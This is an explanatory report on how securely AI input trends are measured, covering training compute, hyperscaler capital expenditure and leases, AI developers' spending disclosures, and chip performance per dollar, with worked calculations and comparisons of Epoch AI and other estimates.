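# Which AI input trends are measured well enough to be uncontested

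## The inputs to AI and what makes a measurement of them secure

The inputs to building artificial intelligence (AI) are money, specialised chips, the computing power of those chips, and better training methods and data. An input trend is the growth of one of these over time. Input trends do not measure what AI systems can do, though forecasters often use them to guess at it.

People who expect very different futures for AI tend to quote the same growth rates for its inputs. Some of those rates are based on company accounts. Others come from statistical fits to a small set of past models, and studies of the same quantity can differ by a factor of ten or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, lists several of the best-known rates side by side on its *Trends in AI* dashboard. In a headline, a rate looks equally solid however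 it was estimated, so it helps to know the method behind each one.

### From dollars to effective compute

The inputs form a chain:

- computing capacity = dollars × performance per dollar
- training compute = computing capacity × share given to one run × length of the run × utilisation
- effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Performance per dollar (or "price-performance") is how much computing each dollar spent on chips buys. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip, the H100, does seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Spending and total computing capacity can grow at different speeds because each year's chips add to those already running. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI computing power tripled while the amount newly installed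 grew 2.7 times.

A developer then uses part of its capacity for a training run, the weeks or months in which a model learns from data. During a run, chips fall well short of their advertised top speed, partly because they wait for memory and for each other. Utilisation, the fraction of top speed they reach, is typically 30 to 50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the organisation fills gaps in its model database.

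Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives companies this formula for it:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the top speed of one chip and U the utilisation. N times H is the capacity given to the run. Epoch AI uses ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, as an example. The model's developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a top speed of 125 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 0.3, and 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

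The compute used in the largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales for years without either figure being wrong. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies, as Epoch AI points out, and a company can also use more of its chips for one run or let the run go on longer. When Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute since 2018, it found that chip speed grew about 1.4 times a year, the number of chips 1.7 times and the length of runs 1.5 times. Utilisation hardly changed, though only 22 models had a figure for it.

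Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with a quarter of the compute, a run of 10²⁵ operations with that method is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ operations with the old one. The larger number is the run's effective compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* uses this definition and adds that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

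Everything earlier in the chain can be counted, at least in principle, because somebody at the company knows how many chips ran and for how long. Efficiency can't be logged this way, because measuring it requires a comparison with a run that usually nobody did. Researchers have to infer it from the test scores, training compute and release dates of past models. The ranges collected in the Epoch AI essay run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold improvement per year, and all of that uncertainty carries over to effective compute.

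### Units and growth rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is a total, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The abbreviations make the two easy to mix up.

Operations vary in precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. The European Commission and Epoch AI count all operations equally regardless of precision, as does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. This keeps the counting simple, but it means that some of the past growth in FLOP per second comes from lower precision. Epoch AI notes that halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

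Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's top speed at 8-bit precision by that of an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because it relies on paper specifications, and real performance can differ.

Growth rates come in three forms, and anyone can convert between them. If a quantity multiplies by g every year, then:

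- doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g
- orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A quantity that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/T each year. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. Their performance therefore grew by a factor of 2 to the power of 12/9, or about 2.5, each year.

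| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Total growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 7.6× |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 32× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000× |

Growth rates that sound similar can produce very different results within a few years. If two quantities start out equal and one grows 3 times a year while the other grows 5 times a year, the second will be almost 13 times as large as the first after five years.

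### Five tests of a measurement

An AI input trend can be uncontested without being well measured, or well measured but still contested. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells those writing the UN climate panel's reports to grade evidence and agreement on separate scales, so that a finding can have high agreement and limited evidence. It also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it.

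Five things make a measured trend more secure: an agreed definition, a direct record, a second estimate based on different data, an uncertainty interval narrow enough to support the claim, and little change when the estimate is revised.

It is hard to agree on a definition even for something as concrete as training compute. For the most powerful models, the European Commission wants companies to include the compute they spend generating private synthetic data (training text or images that another model produced). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But companies may leave out the compute used to train a larger "teacher" model, whose answers the new model learns to imitate, and reward models, which score a model's answers. Epoch AI argues that uses of compute like these affect performance but are left out of existing metrics. Its own database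 records fine-tuning (later training that adapts a finished model) in a separate column. Two people could therefore report different totals for the same model without either making a mistake.

The choice of unit can matter even more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year when measured in 8-bit operations. It grew 4.6 times when measured by an index of how well the chips run AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips.

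A direct record is one that somebody made at the time, such as an invoice or a log of chip hours. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. But as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, companies do not disclose unit sales for most chips and periods, so the counts are estimates based on revenue, prices and press reports. Accurate records can also cover too little. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

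When an input can be estimated from two separate sets of data, an error in one may show up as a disagreement between the estimates. Training compute has a good second method. The European Commission lets companies estimate it either by multiplying chips by time or by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (the small pieces of text it learned from), and then by six. The second method needs no data about the chips. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, it gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

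Some checks are less independent than they look. Epoch AI multiplied chip speed, chip numbers and training time together and got growth of 4.27 times a year, close to the 4.17 from its recorded training compute. But both series come from one database, and Epoch AI had calculated some models' recorded compute from chips and hours, which partly guarantees a match for those models.

The evidence on Nvidia's chip counts is mixed. Epoch AI divided revenue by estimated prices and got 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its relatives) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive had given figures of 4 million and 3 million. The Hopper estimate was closer, but Epoch AI had already adjusted its Hopper prices in response to that disclosure. The Blackwell comparison is therefore probably the fairer test, and that estimate was about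 15% low.

How narrow an interval needs to be depends on the claim it has to support. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates for individual models by how far off they could be in either direction, with 90% confidence: a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". The GPT-4 estimate is graded "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reporting. It is precise enough to show that GPT-4 took far more compute than the language models of 2018, but not to rank GPT-4 against a rival from the same year. Published intervals also tend to leave out the possibility that the definition or the model behind the estimate is wrong, and Mastrandrea and colleagues caution that experts underestimate this kind of uncertainty.

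Revising an estimate shows whether it depended on the particular data or choices behind it. The training-compute trend has held up fairly well. Epoch AI got similar slopes whether it used the 5, 10 or 15 largest models, and its later figure of 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, is close to the earlier 4.2. For algorithmic efficiency, a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues put growth at 3 times a year. A recalculation with updated data left that central value unchanged but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64, according to the Epoch AI essay.

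However, a reported number can also change because it measures something different. Epoch AI has reported growth in AI computing capacity of 3.3 times a year, and its dashboard now shows 2.5. These figures can both be right, because the first is for total capacity since 2022 and the second is for the chips sold each quarter since 2024.

### Level, growth rate and extrapolation

A level is how much of something there is at one moment. For example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. A growth rate is how fast such levels rose in the past, and an extrapolation applies that rate to future years. People arguing about AI often switch between the three without noting the difference.

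A growth rate can be more secure than the levels it comes from, because errors that affect every level by the same proportion cancel out. If Epoch AI had overestimated every model's utilisation by the same proportion, all of its levels would be too high, but the growth rate would still be right. An error that changes over time does not cancel out. If companies put a rising share of their compute into activities that the count leaves out, the count will understate growth.

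Most errors are more random than that. Suppose training compute appears to grow by a factor of 5 each year, and the first and last data points may each be wrong by a factor of 3, independently of each other. A factor of 3 is about 0.48 orders of magnitude. Because independent errors partly offset each other, their combined error is 0.48 × √2, or about 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 4.7.

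Spread over five years, that error is about 0.13 orders of magnitude per year, so the trend of 0.70 could be anything from 0.56 to 0.83, or growth of 3.7 to 6.8 times a year. Over a single year, the whole error falls on one year of growth, and the range widens to between 1.1 and 24 times, even though the data points are no worse. A few bad data points can therefore distort a short series much more than a long one, which is a reason to be wary of claims that a trend sped up or slowed down in the past year.

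This example assumes that the errors in the two points are independent. If both points were off by a factor of 3 in opposite directions, the five-year range would widen to between 3.2 and 7.8. Real trends use many more than two models, which narrows the range.

Extrapolation undoes much of the benefit of a long series. Even if growth of 3.7 to 6.8 times a year continues unchanged for another five years, the total growth over that period could be anywhere from about 660 to 15,000 times.

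The growth in training compute may not continue, and better measurement of the past cannot settle whether it will. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027, according to Epoch AI, though developers might make up the difference by using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* makes its figures for 2030 conditional on the observed trends continuing, while the Epoch AI dashboard says the trends behind training compute appear set to continue through 2030.

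## Spending on AI infrastructure and by AI developers

How well AI spending can be measured depends on who is spending. The hyperscalers are the largest owners of cloud services and data centres, here meaning Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They are listed companies that publish quarterly accounts. Several developers of leading AI models were private until recently, and most of what outsiders knew about their spending came from press reports.

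### Capital expenditure in company accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on assets it will use for years, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Companies listed in the US file a report called a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a 10-K after the full year. Outside auditors must check the accounts in the 10-K, but don't have to audit those in a 10-Q. Both reports include a cash flow statement, and capex figures usually come from its line for purchases of property and equipment.

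A company can also acquire a building or servers through a finance lease, which accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and takes a finance lease on a $5 billion data centre, it adds $15 billion of assets, but its cash capex is close to $10 billion because it pays little when it signs the lease. Only some companies include finance leases in the capex they announce to investors.

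The four largest spenders (the hyperscalers excluding Oracle) spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' figures. The Microsoft figure below comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | Capex in Q3 2026 | Guidance for 2026, as of January | Guidance for 2026, as of October |
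|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn |

Microsoft cut its capex guidance, the company's own forecast, by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. Capex can therefore dip because of a supply shortage, even when demand is strong.

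These totals still depend on how spending is defined. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, but subtracting that from their guidance would not give a reliable estimate of their spending in the last quarter, because Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes finance leases and Amazon's $220 billion forecast covers only cash capex.

### Epoch AI's capex series

Epoch AI gets a consistent measure of spending by using company filings instead of announced figures. Companies have to attach a standard machine-readable tag to each number in their accounts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* uses these tags to add up cash spending and new finance leases at all five hyperscalers. A later Epoch AI analysis counts only cash, because it compares money spent with money coming in. It uses the tag for payments for property, plant and equipment,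 except for Amazon, which uses a slightly different tag. Oracle's financial quarters don't match the calendar, so Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most.

Epoch AI then fits a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly capex:

log(capex) = a + b × t

Here t is time in quarters, so capex multiplies by e^(4b) each year. With b at about 0.133, capex grows about 14% a quarter, or 70% a year, and doubles roughly every 16 months. Both versions of the series have grown at about this rate since 2023, so the treatment of finance leases makes little difference to the trend. Total capex was nearly $500 billion in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued.

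In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion, less than 1% more than projected. A forecast that spending would stay at the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been about 10% too low. Epoch AI's projection was accurate, but this was an easy test because the companies had already announced large increases for the year and one quarter leaves little time for plans to change.

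Spending for all of 2026 is harder to forecast. Epoch AI noted that company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth than its trend did. The four largest spenders have since raised their combined guidance from about $640 billion to between $720 billion and $740 billion, which is closer to Epoch AI's trend. These figures exclude Oracle's spending.

Epoch AI's projections of when capex would exceed cash from operations were less accurate for individual companies. That cash was growing only about 23% a year, more slowly than capex, and the trends for the five companies combined crossed around the third quarter of 2026. The projected crossing was around the first quarter of 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta, but according to Fitzgerald's figures, capex at both companies had already exceeded operating cash by the third quarter of 2026. A single quarter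 can be unusual, and Alphabet's included a fine and a large bill for chip inventory. Still, a trend that fits the group may not fit each member, and an error in either the capex or the cash trend shifts the projected date.

### What the filings leave open

An auditor can confirm how much Amazon spent on property and equipment, but not how much of that was for AI, because Amazon doesn't report AI spending separately. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve, points out that Amazon also spends heavily on warehouses and logistics. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

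That figure describes assets that Amazon built up over many years, and its recent spending leans more towards computing. Its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of that cloud spending is for AI, since cloud companies also host websites and databases. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, think such conventional services probably still bring in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue. Alphabet's AI spending is easier to identify, because it told investors that the vast majority of its third-quarter capex went to technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65% of that infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centres.

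The unknown AI share of capex makes the growth rate of AI spending uncertain, as well as its level. If AI accounts for half of $100 billion in capex and the other half doesn't grow, a 70% rise in the total to $170 billion means that AI spending grew 140%, from $50 billion to $120 billion. The headline rate may therefore understate how fast AI capex has grown, though the gap should shrink as AI takes up more of the total.

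Leasing also keeps some AI spending out of capex. When a company rents a data centre under an operating lease, which works like ordinary rent, it records the payments as running costs, so its capex includes the servers it buys for the building but not the building itself. Soto and colleagues warn that headline capex could understate AI investment more and more as hyperscalers lease more of their capacity. That would make the growth rate too low as well.

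The credit-rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), calculated that the five companies' future lease payments totaled $969 billion at the end of 2025. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. Accounting rules keep such leases off the balance sheet until the tenant gets control of the property. One of the Moody's analysts told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*, that the companies hadn't yet received the service, and had not avoided a liability through clever structuring.

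The $662 billion can't be added to a year's capex because it covers payments spread over many years (Alphabet's leases run for up to 25), Moody's did not discount it to present value, and it includes some leases for things other than data centres.

The figure could also be too low. A company counts a possible renewal only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's reads as more than 70% certain, and few companies can be that sure about their AI hardware needs years from now. Landlords who accept short leases often want a guarantee in return. For example, Meta signed four-year leases worth about $12.3 billion on a data-centre campus owned by a joint venture, with options to stay for up to 20 years. If Meta leaves early and the campus is worth less than a set threshold, which starts at about $28 billion, Meta must pay the difference. Meta judged that it probably wouldn't have to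 pay, so it recorded no liability.

The Moody's count is already out of date. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet had $42.6 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun. A year later, it reported $152 billion of such leases "and other obligations", a category that may be somewhat wider. It also reported $924 billion in future purchase commitments.

Joint ventures also keep construction costs out of a hyperscaler's capex. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will rent the buildings when they are ready. Its partners will pay about $33 billion of the cost, and Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's share, about $8 billion, will appear in its capex.

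A five-company total leaves out spending by other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capex at close to $1 trillion a year. The Federal Reserve economists include CoreWeave, a cloud company, in their capex chart, but other spenders are easy to miss. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had capex of only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly all of its computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) explains that the company now plans to buy some of its own chips and to equip data centres that others operate. Spending that would once have shown up in a hyperscaler's accounts will then show up in Anthropic's, so growth in the five-company total could slow even if growth in the industry's investment didn't.

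Adding all companies' spending together would count some of it twice. For example, when Anthropic rents servers from Google, the rent helps pay for equipment that Alphabet has already counted as capex.

### AI in the national accounts

Official statistics cover the whole economy, but they don't fill these gaps. Soto and colleagues found no line for AI investment in the US national accounts, and the San Francisco Fed (2026) notes that official statistics have no standard industry classification for AI. AI spending is spread across broader categories such as computers, software and research. Data-centre investment is easier to link to AI, but it makes up only about 1% of private business investment in structures, equipment and software.

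Soto and colleagues suggest following three measures together: hyperscaler capex, the Census Bureau's monthly figure for data-centre construction, and investment in computers and related equipment. The construction figure gives an early signal because companies put up buildings before they fill them, but most of a data centre's value is not in the building. The equipment figure includes servers but also ordinary office computers. Some economists instead extend the pre-2023 trend and count everything above it as AI spending, but this gets less reliable as other changes in the economy build up.

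The Federal Reserve economists also built a proxy for AI's contribution to economic growth. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, and adjusted for trade in computers and parts. For each category, the main part of their formula is:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × real growth in the quarter × 4

A much smaller second term corrects for compounding. If investment in computers is 1% of GDP and grows 10% in a quarter, it adds 0.4 percentage points to annualised GDP growth.

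Many of these computers are imported, however, and GDP counts only domestic production. The national accounts don't separate computers imported for businesses from those imported for consumers, so Soto and colleagues count only a fraction of the trade in computers, based on capital goods' share of the country's trade in capital and consumer goods. If computer imports are also 1% of GDP and also grow 10%, and this fraction is 0.6, imports subtract 0.24 points, leaving a net contribution of 0.16 points. If the fraction were 0.8, the net contribution would halve to 0.08 points.

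This sensitivity makes it hard to get a reliable, precise number from the proxy. Software and computers contributed the most between early 2025 and early 2026, but the net effect swung widely from quarter to quarter as imports jumped. The choice of categories is also debatable. The power facilities include some that serve ordinary factories, and the proxy excludes communication equipment, which covers networking gear for data centres but also mobile phones.

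Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. But none of these series isolates the growth of AI investment. The San Francisco Fed instead used the financial reports and earnings calls of public companies, which account for about 60% of business investment.

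### What AI developers spend on computing

In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues called AI developers "particularly opaque". Google and Meta don't publish separate accounts for their AI research units, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares that month and had to publish detailed accounts. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June, although its business also includes rockets and satellites.

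Anthropic published its accounts on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. It listed on Nasdaq in November and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), so its accounts remain private.

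A registration statement must include audited accounts for past full years. Anthropic's figures for 2026 are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The US securities regulator doesn't vouch for the numbers, and the cover page carries the standard notice of this.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI, November) derives the growth rate in its title from these figures. Spending grew about 92-fold in a little over three years, or slightly more than 4 times a year. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives growth of 3 times a year.

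These growth rates are in dollars, and part of Anthropic's recent increase came from paying higher prices for computing. Its computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The third-quarter bill included $5 billion for capacity rented at short notice, which Anthropic said costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50%, the third quarter's computing would have cost about $8.3 billion at long-term prices, and the bill would have grown about 50% from the second quarter instead of nearly 80%.

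A developer's commitments are much larger than its spending and much easier to misread. Within about a week, news reports and commentators gave several totals for Anthropic. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, including about $441 billion that Anthropic could not cancel. Forlini (2026) gave a figure of up to $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Mowshowitz (2026) gave roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. An amended filing on 2 November then listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all of it for computing and infrastructure over roughly two decades. That is more than 20 times Anthropic's current annual rate of spending on computing, so a headline that treats it as spending would be badly wrong.

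The amended filing can also be used to check a press leak. Mowshowitz had cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion, within 1% of the leaked figure, but the adjusted margin was 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Leaked revenue may be fairly trustworthy, but measures that depend on which costs a company chooses to exclude need more caution.

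Outsiders still have to rely on reports and partial disclosures to estimate OpenAI's spending. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Spending by the AI developers within Google and Meta is even harder to estimate. Both companies publish audited totals, but Epoch AI doesn't know how they divide their computing power between their AI developers, cloud customers and other products.

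### Research, staff and data

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 spending of three developers. "R&D compute" is computing used to develop models, including experiments and final training runs. "Inference" is computing used to run finished models for customers.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
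| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff and other | 30% | 43% | 38% |
| Total expenses | $9.7bn | $314m | $312m |

All three companies spent more than half of their money on computing. The Chinese companies' figures come from their listing documents, but Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative". Those estimates rest on reports in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, from before Anthropic published its accounts. Epoch AI calculated the $9.7 billion total by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. It derived the inference cost from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that running the models cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

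MiniMax's and Z.ai's accounts list staff costs separately, at 15% and 23% of expenses respectively. For Anthropic, Epoch AI couldn't separate staff costs from everything else. None of the three breakdowns has a category for data, so what a developer pays to license text, or to hire people to write and grade examples, would mostly fall under "other".

The number of employees is a rough substitute for staff costs, but sources disagree about headcount too. For OpenAI, media reports and market-research firms gave similar numbers until the end of 2023. Since then, the media figures have been about half the firms' figures. The firms don't publish their methods, and an OpenAI researcher has cautioned against the higher numbers. Because the gap opened partway through the series, it also affects the growth rate: a gap that goes from nothing to a factor of 2 over two years changes apparent annual growth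 by a factor of about 1.4. On the media figures, OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by about 3.

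## Computing performance per dollar

How much computing power a company gets for its money depends heavily on which chips it buys and when. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Other estimates are closer to 30% or 40% a year, mostly because researchers define performance and price differently.

### Epoch AI's formula

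Epoch AI takes all the AI chips that companies bought in a quarter and divides their combined performance by their combined cost:

performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i stands for each of 24 types of chip, and chips that sell in larger numbers count for more. The unit numbers are estimates from Epoch AI's chip sales database.

To measure performance, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's top speed by the number of bits in each number it works with. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000 trillion bit-operations per second, the same as a chip that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Moving to lower precision therefore doesn't usually raise the score by itself.

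Prices are harder to find, because most of these chips have no list price. Epoch AI gives each chip one representative price, based on reported deals, executives' statements and order values from around the time the chip began to ship in volume. Only the H100, which Epoch AI groups with the similar H200, has a price that changes by year, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon design their own chips and until recently did not sell them, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. It then converts all prices to 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index.

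A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to the twelve quarters and estimates growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without adjusting for inflation, the rate is 45%.

That growth was uneven. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

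### Working through the published figures

Epoch AI publishes its spending and performance-per-dollar figures for each quarter, so anyone can check the calculation. The table below shows this check for the first and last quarters. Spending is in billions of 2025 dollars, and performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The A100 is the H100's predecessor, the GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips, Trainium2 is Amazon's chip, and TPU v6e is Google's.

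| Quarter | Chip | Spending | Performance per dollar | Performance bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| | H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| | Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| | **Total** | **3.78** | **0.92** | **3.47** |
| Q4 2025 | H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| | GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| | GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
| | Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
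| | TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| | Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
| | **Total** | **60.12** | **2.32** | **139.77** |

The average rose about 2.5-fold, from 0.92 to 2.32, in the 2.75 years between the two quarters. Based on these endpoints, it grew about 40% a year.

A line fitted to all twelve quarters gives 49% a year, more than the endpoints give, because the first quarter is nearly 30% above the line and the last is only 9% above it. The endpoints give 48% a year if the calculation starts one quarter later and 55% if it starts two quarters later.

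The first quarter's average is high because of the mix of chips. Almost a third of the spending went to the "other" group, which includes Google's older chips, counted at their low procurement cost. Over the next few months, companies bought far more H100s, and the average fell from 0.92 to 0.87 even though the figures for both the A100 and the H100 rose slightly.

When the calculation includes only the Nvidia chips that the table names separately, and so excludes Google's and Amazon's chips, performance per dollar rises from 0.75 to 2.13. That is growth of 46% a year based on the endpoints, or 48% based on a line fitted to all twelve quarters. The low prices for Google's and Amazon's chips therefore affect the starting level substantially but hardly change the fitted trend.

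Nearly all of the growth comes from companies switching to better chips. Epoch AI holds each chip's price constant in nominal dollars, except the H100's, so the GB200's figure rises from 1.72 to 1.76 over a year only because of inflation. The series would not reflect any undisclosed discounts Nvidia gave large customers or higher prices it charged during a shortage. Growth comes in spurts because it slows once most buyers have switched to a new generation, then picks up when the next one arrives. In the last quarter of 2025, the average rose by only about 2%.

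Epoch AI calculated its interval by bootstrapping, which refits the line many times to random resamples of the data. This measures how much the rate depends on the scatter between quarters, but it can't detect whether the prices are wrong. The interval may also be too narrow, because neighbouring quarters reflect the same chip generation and so are not fully independent.

### Other definitions of performance and price

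Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) fitted exponential trends to the specifications of 102 models from 2007 to 2025. They found that performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit calculations and 31.3% a year for 32-bit calculations.

Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so their 40.8% is best compared with Epoch AI's 45%. The two figures are fairly close, given how much the studies' periods and methods differ. However, the studies are not fully independent, because Del Sozzo and colleagues took some of their launch prices from Epoch AI's data. Some of those prices are also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* fills them in from news coverage and price archives.

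The two studies also treat precision differently. Nvidia's early GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for those years. Their 16-bit trend includes a switch from 32 bits to 16, which roughly doubles speed, adding about 4% a year over the 18 years. Epoch AI's measure would leave out this gain because it multiplies speed by the number of bits.

Multiplying speed by bits doesn't always remove the effect of precision. Going from 8 bits to 4 more than triples the speed of Nvidia's B300, from about 4,500 trillion operations per second to 14,000 trillion, so its score rises from 36,000 trillion to 56,000 trillion. The choice of speed matters because the GB300, which belongs to the same Blackwell Ultra generation, made up more than half of chip spending at the end of 2025. If the GB300's figure in the table uses its 4-bit speed, switching to the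 8-bit speed would cut growth between the endpoints from 40% a year to about 30%.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat specialized hardware. Since 2017, Nvidia's GPUs have included Tensor Cores, units that multiply grids of numbers quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues use the Tensor Core speed for every GPU that has one, and find that 16-bit performance (before dividing by price) grew 62% a year. Epoch AI, which counted the gains from Tensor Cores separately, found 36%. Newer chips can also skip some of the zeros in a calculation (sparsity support). If a program can use this, the 16-bit gain per dollar rises from 40.8% to 49.7% a year.

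All of these figures describe arithmetic at top speed, and AI chips also have to move data in and out of memory. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory capacity per dollar grew only 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth (the speed at which data moves) only 7.8%. A job that spends most of its time waiting for memory has therefore become cheaper much more slowly than the headline rates suggest.­

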